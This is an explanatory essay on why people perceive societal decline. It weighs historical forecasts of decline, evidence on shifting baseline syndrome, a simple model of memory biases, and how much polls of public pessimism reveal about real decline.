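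Hong (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Decline Narratives in Human Societies*, tries to explain why so many cultures have stories of decline. Hong partly relies on the same two biases as BEAM, but because nobody remembers a golden age, he adds two processes that affect stories. According to *An Imagined Golden Past*, an earlier version of the paper, stories become exaggerated, and people make marvels more believable by placing them in a past too distant for anyone to check. Taub (2026), in *Were Things Really Better In The Past?*, gives Hong's example of medieval alchemy. Nobody could make the philosopher's stone, but believers could explain this by supposing that the ancients had known how and later generations had lost the knowledge.

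Hong's examples have the same weakness as a collection of complaints about the young, because someone looking for golden ages will find them. Hong also contrasts traditional societies, which tell stories of decline, with industrial ones, which tell stories of progress. If everyone shares the same biases, something else must explain that difference, and centuries of visible technical improvement are an obvious candidate.

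Cyclical theories hold that every society eventually declines. The Greek historian Polybius thought that monarchy decays into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule, after which a single ruler takes over again. In the fourteenth century, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued that comfort weakens the solidarity that brings a dynasty to power, so dynasties seldom last longer than three generations, or about 120 years. The Ottoman dynasty, which was already ruling when he wrote, lasted until 1922. *What are patterns of rise and decline?* explains that in the twentieth century the German writer Oswald Spengler applied the idea to whole civilizations, which he compared to organisms that are born, mature, age and die. The British historian Arnold Toynbee borrowed Spengler's concept but, according to UnHerd, welcomed the West's gradual decline.

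Believers in degeneration thought that people were getting weaker in body and mind. The physician Max Nordau argued in *Degeneration* (1892) that the strain of modern life had exhausted people's nerves, and he used fashionable artists and writers as examples. But he thought that by the end of the twentieth century people would probably have adapted, and could read huge amounts of news and answer the telephone all day without harm. The American historian Brooks Adams argued in *The Law of Civilization and Decay* (1895) that societies lose their energy as financiers replace soldiers and priests. *Declinism Is America and Mitt Can Too* (2012) traces his family's pessimism back to President John Adams. By 1814 the president thought that "sects" and "factions" threatened the country's existence, though the conflict that nearly broke it up, in 1861, was over slavery.

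The best-known guide to these later writers is *The Idea of Decline in Western History* (1997) by the American historian Arthur Herman. It traces the idea without settling whether the West is declining, as Publishers Weekly's *The Idea of Decline in Western History* notes. Hudson Institute's *The Declinist Imagination*, an interview with Herman, draws the lesson that the problem is the perception of decline rather than decline itself. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb drew a different lesson in a review quoted in Writers Reps' *The Idea of Decline in Western History*. She argued that a civilization that loses confidence in its own ideas is already declining, and that Herman's book contains powerful evidence that the West has lost that confidence.

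### Spengler's Caesars and Ehrlich's famines

Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922) includes tables that match the stages of different civilizations. He dated the West's age of money and democracy to 1800–2000, and the rise of "Caesarism", or rule by powerful individuals, to 2000–2200. The dictators of the 1930s came decades before this period. An elected leader who gathers power today would fit the forecast, but it has more than 170 years left. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because Spengler thought that Caesars could leave old institutions standing, as Augustus kept the Roman Senate. An admirer could therefore count almost any dominant president as evidence for it.

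In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people in all. Ehrlich also expected the world's death rate to rise, but it fell. He was right that the population would keep growing fast, but farmers increased their harvests faster by using fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice.

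### Kennedy and Huntington on American decline

Kennedy (1987) argued in *The United States*, a chapter of the bestseller *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, that no country can stay ahead for ever, because economies grow at different speeds. Leading powers also tend to keep military commitments from a time when they were stronger, which Kennedy called "imperial overstretch". He suggested that the size, population and resources of the United States would naturally give it perhaps 16 or 18% of the world's wealth and power. He expected its share, which had been 40% or more in 1945, to keep falling towards that level.

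At first, events seemed to refute Kennedy. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had broken up, Japan's long boom was over, and an American-led coalition had easily won the first Gulf War. Kennedy (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, admits that his book might have been badly timed if it had come out that year. The longer record supports him more. The table gives shares of world output from Sanyal, Arora and Sharma (2026), in *The World in Purchasing Power Parity*, which adjusts for price differences between countries.

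| | 1992 | 2000 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.7% | 20.4% | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| China | 4.0% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 19.6% |
| Japan | 8.2% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

Kennedy had named both China and Japan as future great powers. China's share has grown almost fivefold, but Japan's has more than halved.

Whether the United States has reached its "natural" share depends on the measure. American output in 2025 was about $30.8 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $210.3 trillion when adjusted for price differences between countries and at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. The American share is 14.6% with the adjustment, already below Kennedy's range, and 26.0% at market rates, still far above it. Kennedy didn't specify a method, and he said only that the process would take "a long time".

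In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (1988), the political scientist Samuel Huntington counted that year's alarm as the fifth wave of American declinism since the 1950s. Earlier waves had followed the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, the Vietnam War and the energy crisis. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) notes that each time, the predicted decline did not happen. Some of the evidence behind the alarms was false. After Sputnik, various experts claimed that the Soviet Union had thousands of long-range missiles, about a hundred times the CIA's estimate, and even the CIA's figure was too high. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and as president he came to suspect that it was a myth.

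Huntington also made a forecast, quoted in Phenomenal World, that the United States would probably keep its position as long as Americans regularly became convinced that they were about to lose it. American investment and profits recovered strongly in the 1990s. Since 2000, however, the country's share of world output has fallen by more than a quarter on the price-adjusted measure, even though many Americans have predicted decline. Its manufacturing output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000 and was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2000. Huntington's defenders can point out that Americans still have 3.4 times the average world income, by Sanyal and colleagues' figures, and that no other country has comparable military reach.

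### Turchin's forecast of unrest

In 2010 the scientist Peter Turchin wrote in the journal *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe the model behind this forecast. It multiplies three quantities to produce an index of political stress:

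Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

The first, mass mobilisation potential, rises when wages lag behind the economy and when more people are in their twenties or live in cities. The second, elite mobilisation potential, rises when too many people compete for high incomes and government posts. The third, state fiscal distress, is government debt relative to the size of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The model multiplies these three quantities, so if each rises by 25%, the index nearly doubles (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

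Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast by counting riots and anti-government demonstrations in newspaper-based records up to 2018. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain showed a similar pattern. Unrest had been falling or low for decades before the forecast, so extending the recent trend could not have produced it.

Turchin's forecast is the most successful of the five, but he predicted unrest, a much smaller claim than the fall of a civilization. He also gave no figure for how much unrest would count, and he helped to score the forecast himself. He and Korotayev checked their records against a second database, but that comparison stops in 2010, when the forecast begins. Unrest rose at about the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model, so a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis might explain much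 of the rise. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots, and an increase in peaceful protest doesn't necessarily mean that a country is in decline.

Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast was about the decade as a whole, although Dahl (2013) summarised it as a risk of crisis peaking in 2020. Dahl's version looks impressive after that year's protests and riots over the police killing of George Floyd. But Turchin and Korotayev also describe a separate pattern of American unrest peaking about every fifty years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Someone could have used that pattern to predict a peak around 2020 without any model of wages or elites, though it has an exception, since there was no peak in 1820.

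### Why so many forecasts are hard to score

A prediction that a civilization will fall can't be proven wrong if it gives no date. According to Polybius, the Roman general Scipio watched Carthage burn in 146 BC and feared that Rome would one day suffer the same fate. The western empire lasted another six centuries. Knowing how long societies usually survive isn't enough to predict when one will fall, because theories disagree about how a civilization's age affects how long it has left. If civilizations live for about a thousand years, as Spengler thought, one that is 900 years old has about a century left. *Theories and Models*, a survey of ideas about collapse, describes the opposite view, that the longer a civilization has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. In a simple version of that rule, the 900-year-old civilization would be expected to last another 900 years.

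A dated claim of decline can't be checked unless it is clear what was supposed to happen on that date. According to the London Review of Books, the American novelist Gore Vidal wrote that the American empire died in September 1985, when the country became a debtor. Yet Kennedy's book puts the number of American armed forces members abroad that year at 520,000. Vidal was right about the debt, but whether the empire had died depends on what he meant by "empire".

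Relative decline is also easy to confuse with absolute decline. Suppose a country's economy grows by 2% a year while the world's grows by 3.5%. After thirty years the country produces 81% more than before, but its share of world output is 35% smaller. Kennedy stressed that he meant relative decline and called it "perfectly natural". Whether his prediction seems right therefore depends on whether readers take it to be about poverty or about shares of world output.

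Even a real collapse can be good for some people. *The People's History of Collapse* points out that the fall of an empire might free many of the poor from slavery, although regions that depended on the empire's trade could suffer badly.

Finally, a warning can lead people to prevent the decline it describes. Huntington credited the declinists with this, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Huntington's “Errors of Endism” at Thirty* (2019) quotes his view that mistaken optimism is far more dangerous than mistaken declinism. But crediting a warning requires showing that people acted on it and that the danger would have arrived if they hadn't. After Sputnik, Americans did spend more on weapons, research and education. But warnings could not have closed the missile gap, which did not exist, and the Soviet economy failed to overtake America's largely because it slowed down. American alarm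 did little to cause that slowdown, and it can't explain why Japan's boom ended either.

Ehrlich's book has a similar problem. Plant breeders began developing the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India was importing the seed before *The Population Bomb* came out. Earlier warnings about hunger may well have helped to fund that work, but Ehrlich had said that no new programme could prevent the famines, so he was wrong even if one did.

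### Warnings that came true

The western Roman Empire fell in AD 476, by the usual dating, and some Romans expected it to. In 396, fourteen years before the Goths sacked Rome, the Christian scholar Jerome, who had reports of invasions, wrote in a letter that the Roman world was collapsing. A much older prediction came closer to the date, though it was based on weaker evidence. According to a legend, Romulus saw twelve vultures when he founded Rome, and an augur in the first century BC took this to mean that the city's people would last 1,200 years. Counted from the traditional founding in 753 BC, that period ended in about AD 448, 28 years before the empire fell.

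Britain's relative decline is easier to measure. Its share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9% in 1880 to 13.6% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 8.5% to 14.8%, according to figures from Kennedy's book reproduced in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (kwharbaugh, 2005). People in all the main British parties noticed and campaigned for "national efficiency". In 1904 the economist W. A. S. Hewins asked how the country would equip its fleets and armies if foreign competition destroyed its iron industry. He was right about the competition, but British industry survived well enough to supply much of what the country needed in two world wars.

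Kennedy thinks that such campaigns confirm decline, since nobody would have started one when Britain's lead was secure. He cites G. K. Chesterton's remark that a strong man doesn't worry about his bodily efficiency. But Americans were just as worried in 1957, and the United States then grew strongly for a decade. The political scientist Joseph Nye also objected to the comparison with Britain, telling American Heritage that Britain had been under pressure from a rising Germany, while America's military rival had severely declined.

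A careful reader at the time could have told some of the true warnings from the false ones. Anyone in 1904 could look up steel output and see that Germany had been making more than Britain since the 1890s. The missile gap rested on guesses about a secret programme, and President Eisenhower, who had better information, knew it was false. However, checking the figures only shows whether a decline has already begun. Japan's growth in 1988 was as well documented as Germany's in 1904, and so was the population growth that alarmed Ehrlich. In both cases the figures were right, but the trend people expected didn't follow. Kennedy recalls that the historian Zara Steiner used to ask how anyone in the early 1930s could have known that a new age had begun, and that she thought most people probably wouldn't recognise such a change in their own time.

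### How often such forecasts come true

Nobody can say what percentage of these forecasts come true, because nobody has a complete list. Historians remember the ones that sold well, were spectacularly wrong or turned out to be right. It is also unclear how to count them. Huntington's five waves could count as five failed forecasts or as one repeated forecast, and Spengler's forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong.

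The choice of country also affects how accurate pessimists appear. All five waves were about the United States, which has survived. A count of warnings about the Soviet Union would make pessimists look more accurate. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and predicted that it would break up after a war with China. No such war took place, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, seven years after the date in his title.

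Measuring a real success rate requires predictions that were written down in advance and allowed for good outcomes as well as bad. In 2007 Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council set out to forecast both the rise and the loss of high levels of democracy over the years 2010–2020. Cincotta (2021) judged that the forecasts had done surprisingly well overall but had been too optimistic, since democracy mostly declined during that decade.

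Forecasts of collapse or mass starvation by a date in the near future should usually fail, because such events are rare. If states lasted 300 years on average, only about one in thirty would end in any given decade, so a forecaster would need very good evidence to predict that a particular state will. Forecasts that a leading power will decline relative to others have a better record, as Britain and the United States both show, but they seldom include a date. Earlier false alarms also don't prove that the next warning is wrong. As The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009) argues, the conditions that let America recover after the Cold War may no longer exist.

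## How people can also miss a real decline

People who wrongly think society is getting worse can also miss a real decline. Ecologists have studied this error the most, because records of fish, birds and forests sometimes show losses that living people have forgotten or never knew about. Their main explanation is shifting baseline syndrome, in which people measure later losses from a starting point that was already low.

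### Shifting baseline syndrome

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named shifting baselines syndrome in a 1995 essay for the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measured decline from the stocks they had seen early in their careers, and so overlooked what had disappeared before then. He later applied the idea to society as well as nature in *The Solutions Journal*.

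Suppose a fish stock halves every thirty years, the length of a fisher's career. Over three successive careers it falls from 1,000 tonnes to 500, then 250, then 125. Each fisher sees the stock halve, but none sees the full loss of seven-eighths. If an official asks the third fisher what a healthy stock looks like, the answer will be 250 tonnes, a quarter of the original.

H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, noticed the pattern before Pauly. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes his 1903 report, for which fishers had said whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Dannevig found that their opinions changed remarkably evenly from the youngest to the oldest.

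Researchers distinguish two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, people judge by their own experience and never learn what earlier generations knew. In personal amnesia, people forget the different conditions they once experienced and believe that things were always as they are now. Fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, seem to show generational amnesia. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets recognised that one species of shark had been overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. An older fisher who had caught many of these sharks but now believed they had always been rare would have personal amnesia.

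Comparing age groups can reveal generational amnesia, because older people remember conditions that younger people never experienced. It is a poor way to detect personal amnesia, because older people who have forgotten those conditions would give the same answers as the young.

### Checking people's beliefs against records

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) compared the beliefs of 1,018 people with official records of Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin, China. The new town replaced farmland, fishponds and villages, and the city later restored wetlands and cleaned up the river. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020.

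The more recently people had come to know the area, the less they knew about its earlier condition. By the study's estimate, someone who arrived ten years later than an otherwise similar person would answer about 21% fewer questions about the old environment correctly (e^(−0.024 × 10) ≈ 0.79). There were only five such questions, so the difference is about one question at most. Age did not predict knowledge once the researchers allowed for how long people had known the place, so a 60-year-old newcomer to Qunli seems to have known no more about its past than a young newcomer. This is useful because in most studies the oldest people also have the longest experience.

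The evidence for personal amnesia in Qunli is weaker. People tended to say green space, water quality and fish had improved. Gao and colleagues count this as personal amnesia in people who had known the area before 2009, because conditions had got worse before they got better. But the river had more species of fish in 2020 than the 56 it had in 1990. Someone who had arrived in 1990 and said the fish had improved would have missed the fall in between but been right about the overall change.

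Britain has good long-term counts of birds, so researchers can check people's beliefs about them. Jones, Turvey and colleagues asked hundreds of people about the past and present numbers of ten local species for *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020). Younger people were generally worse at recognising how the numbers had changed, although knowledge and experience of nature helped to close the gap, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020).

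Professionals may be less prone to the problem. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth found that experience had no significant effect on British managers' estimates of current and past bird numbers, or on their views of what the numbers should be. They calculated that any effect too small for their sample to detect would have little practical importance. Managers of nature reserves can look up bird counts, so they depend less on what they saw when they were young.

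### Forgetting a better past or inventing one

The broadest evidence for shifting baselines is *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), which reviewed 73 studies containing 77 comparisons between people of different ages or lengths of experience. In 55 of the comparisons, older people remembered better conditions or saw more deterioration. Younger people did so in 9, and the other 13 were unclear.

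In Mastroianni and Gilbert's psychology studies, older people usually reported a larger total fall in morality than younger people did, and the researchers consider that fall an illusion. Ecologists who find a similar age difference tend to assume that older people are right and that younger people don't know what has been lost. The age difference alone can't show who is right, because it would look the same if older people had imagined the loss.

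Soga and Gaston acknowledge this problem, and few of the studies they reviewed included records that could settle it. They reply that nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That is a good reason to think that the older people were right about the direction of the change, but not that they were right about its size. For example, a fisher whose daily catch has fallen from 60 kg to 30 kg may remember catching 100 kg.

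The review has other limits. It counted how many comparisons pointed each way without weighing how large or reliable each one was. Studies that found no age difference may also have gone unpublished, particularly in fisheries, where the idea began. No study followed the same people over time, so none could show a person's baseline shifting.

The psychologists and ecologists agree that people know little about conditions before their own time. If people assume that earlier decades were much like the first years they know about, they will see no change across those decades, whatever really happened. Respondents in study 5b showed this pattern, as their ratings of morality were flat for the years before they were born. Ignorance of the past can therefore hide an improvement as easily as a decline.

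The real conflict is between personal amnesia and the biased memory in BEAM, which distort people's memories of their own past in opposite directions. Personal amnesia makes people forget that the past was better than the present, while biased memory makes them remember an ordinary past as better than it was. If personal amnesia were the only error, people who had lived through a decline would say that little had changed. Biased memory alone would lead them to notice every real decline and exaggerate it.

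### A model that combines the two errors

The same person can make both errors, as a simple model illustrates. Let *P* be how good things were in the past and *N* how good they are now, so that the true change is *N* − *P*. Suppose that memory pulls the past towards the present, so that only a share *w* of the difference between them survives, and also brightens it by an amount *r*. The remembered past is then *wP* + (1 − *w*)*N* + *r*. Suppose too that bad news makes the present look worse than it is by an amount *d*, so people see it as *N* − *d*. Subtracting the remembered past from the present as people see it gives

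perceived change = *w*(*N* − *P*) − (*d* + *r*)

or, writing *b* for the total of *d* and *r*,

perceived change = *w* × true change − *b*

The table shows what people would perceive with each error alone and with both together. The numbers are invented.

| | No real change | Real fall of 2 | Real rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pulled towards the present (*w* = 0.3, *b* = 0) | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
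| Past too bright and present too dark (*w* = 1, *b* = 1) | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Both errors (*w* = 0.3, *b* = 1) | −1 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

With both errors, people perceive a decline in all three cases, even when things have improved, so they would tell a pollster each time that things had got worse. They also barely register what really happened, since the true changes in the table differ by as much as 4 points but the perceived ones differ by only 1.2.

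In the model, people exaggerate small declines and underestimate large ones. The threshold is a fall of *b*/(1 − *w*), here about 1.4, at which perceived and true change are equal. People notice an improvement only if it is greater than *b*/*w*, or about 3.3.

Nobody has measured *w* or *b*, so the model shows only that the two errors are compatible. One finding from Protzko and Schooler's 2022 survey fits the model. On average, American adults did not think the young were improving in any of the qualities they rated, including the ability to wait for a reward, which the marshmallow tests suggest had improved. But Americans noticed progress in the treatment of people with disabilities, so *w* must be higher, or *b* lower, for some subjects than for others.

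When *b* is zero, people still sense a little of a real fall. They miss it completely only if memory keeps none of the difference, or if they see the present as better than it is. For example, with *w* at 0.3 and *b* at −1, a real fall of 2 feels like a rise of 0.4. This could happen where people mostly hear good news about the present, or where they hear nothing about the thing in decline and assume it is fine.

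### When each error is more likely

People are most likely to miss a loss that happens slowly. After a sudden change, they still clearly remember how things were, which helps explain why so many Americans noticed the jump in murders in 2020. In Arraial do Cabo, by contrast, fishers gradually switched to other species as large fish disappeared. Their main catch is now fish that were once unimportant or useful only as bait.

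People are also more likely to miss losses that are hard to see. In Qunli, more people answered "don't know" about the number of fish species than about green space or water quality, since nobody can count species by looking at a river. Even so, more than 80% gave an answer about the fish, and most answers about all three subjects were correct. A single murder, by contrast, can be so shocking that it gives people a false idea of the trend.

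News coverage can lead people to imagine a decline or to miss a real one. Constant reports of crime make the present look bad, while a loss that journalists don't cover may not affect people's opinion of the present at all. Reassuring coverage can also hide a loss. People in Qunli who learned about the local environment from television, which is state-run, correctly answered about 8% fewer questions about its earlier condition. One woman, citing television programmes, wrongly told Gao and colleagues that the river had never been seriously polluted this century. However, people who choose to get their information from television may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

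Good records can correct both errors. Oyster reefs once lined much of southern Australia's coast, but they almost disappeared, and people forgot how extensive they had been until researchers studied historical sources. Alleway and colleagues report that governments and private donors then began paying for restoration, and that more than 40 projects were planned or under way by 2023. But records do little for people who never look at them, as Americans' beliefs about crime show.

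A loss is especially easy to overlook once no one alive remembers what was lost, and people can forget quickly. In 2006 an expedition searched the Yangtze River for the baiji, a species of dolphin, and found none. Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010) reports that when Samuel Turvey, a member of the expedition, returned two years later to interview people in fishing communities, they were already forgetting the baiji.

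But the same lack of witnesses makes it easier to invent a better past, because nobody can contradict the story. Alleway and colleagues warn that conservationists sometimes imagine that landscapes were untouched before modern times, although people had looked after many of them for thousands of years. Colonial governments used this idea to justify taking land from the people who lived on it. A mistaken baseline can also make an improvement look like a problem. When a species recovers, people who grew up without it may think there are too many or that it doesn't belong.

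### Getting used to new technologies

If people take what they grew up with as normal, they should worry more about technologies that arrived later. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (Protzko and Schooler, 2023) tested this in a survey of 1,500 American adults in December 2019. Participants ticked which of 24 technologies and social changes they had experienced growing up, and which they thought were contributing to a decline in the young.

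They mostly blamed recent arrivals.

| Item | Share who blamed it |
|---|---|
| Social media | 72.9% |
| The internet | 58.8% |
| Smartphones | 53.9% |
| Video games at home | 46.9% |
| Television | 31.0% |
| Radio | 5.3% |
| Reading novels | 2.1% |
| Jazz | 1.5% |
| Ballroom dancing | 1.3% |

Most of the items near the bottom once caused serious alarm. In 1843 an American magazine urged readers who wanted to preserve young people's innocence not to let them waltz, and in the 1930s and 1940s researchers studied how radio might be affecting children.

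People were also more likely to blame something if they had grown up without it. Among those who had grown up without heavy metal music, 17% blamed it, compared with 10% of those who had grown up with it. For social media, the figures were 74% and 66%. One graph caption in Protzko and Schooler's 2022 preprint gives this result backwards, with people more likely to blame what they had experienced. The figures for both items contradict the caption, and the published paper corrects it.

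Another of the paper's figures is too large. Protzko and Schooler report that people were 56% more likely to blame something they had not grown up with. This fits their simplest comparison, which found a gap of 9 percentage points (for example, 25% against 16%). But that comparison mixes different items. Few participants had grown up with social media and nearly all had grown up with radio, so some of the gap may be because people think social media are worse than radio. When the researchers allowed for differences between the items, the gap shrank to 4 points. On average, about 21% of participants blamed each item, so a 4-point gap means people were roughly a fifth more likely to blame something they had not grown up with.

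The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age, so it isn't only due to older people judging the young more harshly. But people who adopt a technology early may already have a better opinion of it than others do. The researchers also told participants that children appeared to be in decline, which probably raised the share who blamed each item. It is less clear why that would affect the comparison between people who had grown up with an item and people who hadn't.

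Protzko and Schooler asked half the participants about their own childhoods first, to see whether a reminder would affect their answers. According to the paper's abstract, this weakened the link between inexperience and blame, but the results show a slightly stronger link, with a gap of 5 points instead of 3. Remembering a technology from childhood may have made people more forgiving of it, but the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

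The survey suggests that alarm about a new technology can turn into acceptance within a generation, as people who grew up with it replace those who didn't. But this may not always happen. Two-thirds of those who had grown up with social media still blamed it, and nearly a third of all participants blamed television, which has been in most American homes since the 1950s.

Protzko and Schooler did not test whether any of the items harmed the young, and they point out that a new technology could be dangerous. People may have stopped worrying about jazz because they saw that it did no harm. But if a technology did make life worse, people who grew up with it would have no earlier life to compare it with and might accept it as readily as jazz.

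## What a widespread sense of decline is worth as evidence

In a 2015 survey cited by Mastroianni and Gilbert, 76% of Americans wanted their government to give high priority to the country's "moral breakdown". Such widespread agreement is strong evidence of a real breakdown only if people say such things much more often when morals are declining than when they aren't.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a dog barks on 90% of nights when there is a burglar and on 10% of nights when there isn't. The likelihood ratio for barking is 9, so barking is a good reason to check for a burglar. If the dog barks on 90% of nights whether or not there is a burglar, the ratio is 1, and barking is no evidence either way.

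Suppose that in 95% of countries in decline, most people report a decline, and that in 84% of countries not in decline, most people report one too. Suppose also that someone who hasn't seen any polls thinks a particular country has a 30% chance of being in decline. Out of 1,000 such countries, 300 would be in decline and 700 would not. Most people would report a decline in 285 of the 300 and 588 of the 700. Of those 873 countries, 285, or about 33%, would really be in decline. A poll in which most people report a decline would therefore raise the probability by only about 3 points.

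In the other 127 countries, most people don't report a decline. Only 15 of these countries, or about 12%, are in decline. The absence of the complaint changes the probability of decline much more than the complaint does, because the likelihood ratio is about 0.31 (0.05/0.16) for its absence and about 1.13 (0.95/0.84) for the complaint.

These figures are only illustrative. The 95% is invented, and the 84% is the share of American survey questions on which a majority reported moral decline. Using it as the rate of false alarms assumes that none of those questions was about a real decline, which is disputed. If half the questions had been about real declines, and majorities had reported 95% of those, the rate of false alarms on the other half would be 73%. The table shows how the results change with this rate, keeping the 95% and the 30% the same.

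| Rate of false alarms | Likelihood ratio of the complaint | Chance of decline if most people report one | Chance of decline if most people don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| 84% | 1.13 | 33% | 12% |
| 73% | 1.30 | 36% | 7% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 45% | 4% |

Even if false alarms were as rare as 50%, a majority reporting decline would leave the chance of a real one below half.

More polls add little evidence of a decline. If people report decline because of how they remember the past or what they see in the news, the same causes affect every poll, so the fiftieth adds almost nothing to the first. If each poll were instead independent evidence, fifty of them would multiply the odds of a decline by more than 400 and make it almost certain.

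A lack of complaints is reassuring only about things people would notice. If fish species disappeared from a river, for example, residents might report the loss far less than 95% of the time. If they were equally likely to report a loss whether or not one had happened, we could learn nothing from their silence either.

### When the number of complaints changes

This calculation counts both 51% and 89% as "most people", which discards useful information. A sudden change in the share of people who complain can be better evidence than the share itself, because it is less common. If complaints jumped by 15 points in 20% of the years when things get much worse and in 5% of other years, a jump would have a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to raise a 30% chance of decline to 63%.

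In almost every year that Gallup asked, a majority of Americans said crime was rising, so a majority alone is weak evidence that it was. Changes in the share may be better evidence, since it rose when murders jumped in 2020 and has dropped sharply since 2023, as crime has fallen.

Neither kind of signal is fully reliable. The public was least worried about rising crime in 2001, one of the few years when crime had probably risen. Lopez and Graham note that crimes other than homicide fell almost throughout the period from 2000 to 2014, and that the exception was between 2000 and 2001.

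Party loyalty can also produce a sharp change, as it did when Republicans and Democrats swapped opinions about crime after the 2024 election. One check is whether the change began before the presidency changed hands. Gallup found that the share of Americans afraid to walk alone at night near their home fell from 40% in 2023 to 35% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. The first drop came while Joe Biden was still president, so Donald Trump's return can't explain it.

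### Biased and uninformative

People's answers about decline are informative only if they change when the world does. Showing that people are too gloomy proves only that they are biased, and biased answers can still be informative. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy can still show whether its owner has gained weight, but a scale stuck at 80 kilos can't, even if its owner happens to weigh 80.

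Inflation is a good test of public perceptions, because statisticians measure it every month and the European Commission regularly asks consumers how much they think prices have risen. *Making sense of consumers’ inflation perceptions and expectations* (Meyler and Reiche, 2021) found that people in the euro area had on average put inflation at 8.7% since 2004, when it was actually 1.5%. But when people were asked only whether prices were rising faster or more slowly, their answers broadly followed changes in actual inflation.

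Because the error varies, an economist can't reliably estimate inflation by subtracting about 7 points from people's estimates. Perceptions and actual inflation diverged most noticeably after the introduction of euro notes and coins, and the match between people's numerical estimates and actual inflation was fairly weak from 2016 to 2020. Buelens reports in *Gone, But Not Forgotten* that even once inflation had fallen after the post-pandemic surge in prices, people still thought it was well above the official rate.

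People also seem to track some prices more closely than others. Hahn and Marencak, in *Inflation perceptions and monetary policy implications for the euro area*, compared changes in perceived inflation with changes in the prices of food, energy and everything else between 2004 and 2025. Together these prices explained about half of the variation in perceptions. Food alone explained 39%, although it accounted for only 19% of the variation in actual inflation. Energy explained only about 5% of the variation in perceptions, although it accounted for 60% of the variation in actual inflation. This may be because people buy food so often. People's answers about inflation are therefore informative, but they partly reflect grocery prices rather than inflation as a whole.

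Even people who give these high figures don't seem to take them literally. Andre, Schaffranka and Weber point out in *Upward bias in inflation perceptions persists* (2026) that households expecting 10% inflation don't spend as if they believed it, though they do respond when their expectations change.

### Misjudging how opinions have changed

Psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data on how well Americans know their country's recent past. Mastroianni and Dana (2022) picked 51 questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, on subjects such as gun control, abortion and immigration. They asked 943 Americans to estimate how people had answered 20 of these questions in the earliest and latest years of polling.

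In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Mastroianni reports that people's average estimate of how public opinion had changed was wrong on 98% of the questions. People overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, but it had fallen. Old and young people were equally biased, even about years that only the old could remember. Mastroianni and Dana concluded that people rely on a stereotype in which the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal.

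*The accuracy of gist* (Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, 2025) reanalysed these data, including a second round of participants, and found that people's perceptions were fairly accurate. Across the 51 questions, the correlation between perceived and actual change was 0.71, so one accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Two other American data sets gave almost the same result. Across all three, an average of 70% of the people who thought an opinion had become more or less common got the direction right.

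Both results can be true because they answer different questions. Mastroianni and Dana counted an average estimate as wrong if it differed from the true change by more than chance would explain. About 370 people answered each question in the first study, so if their estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, an average only 3 points off would have counted as wrong. Vartanova and colleagues' correlation is unaffected by errors of this kind and measures whether people think opinion has changed most where it really has. They found that people's estimates do vary with the real changes, despite the bias that Mastroianni and Dana found.

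However, a correlation of 0.71 may make people look better informed than they are. Mastroianni and Dana chose their subjects by asking people which opinions had changed, which probably favoured large and well-known changes. Someone who knew nothing about the polls could also do fairly well by assuming that every opinion had become more liberal, especially on the most political subjects. Vartanova and colleagues reply that a general bias would not help people tell which opinions had changed quickly and which slowly. This is true of a stereotype applied equally to every subject, but people may apply it more strongly to some subjects than to others.

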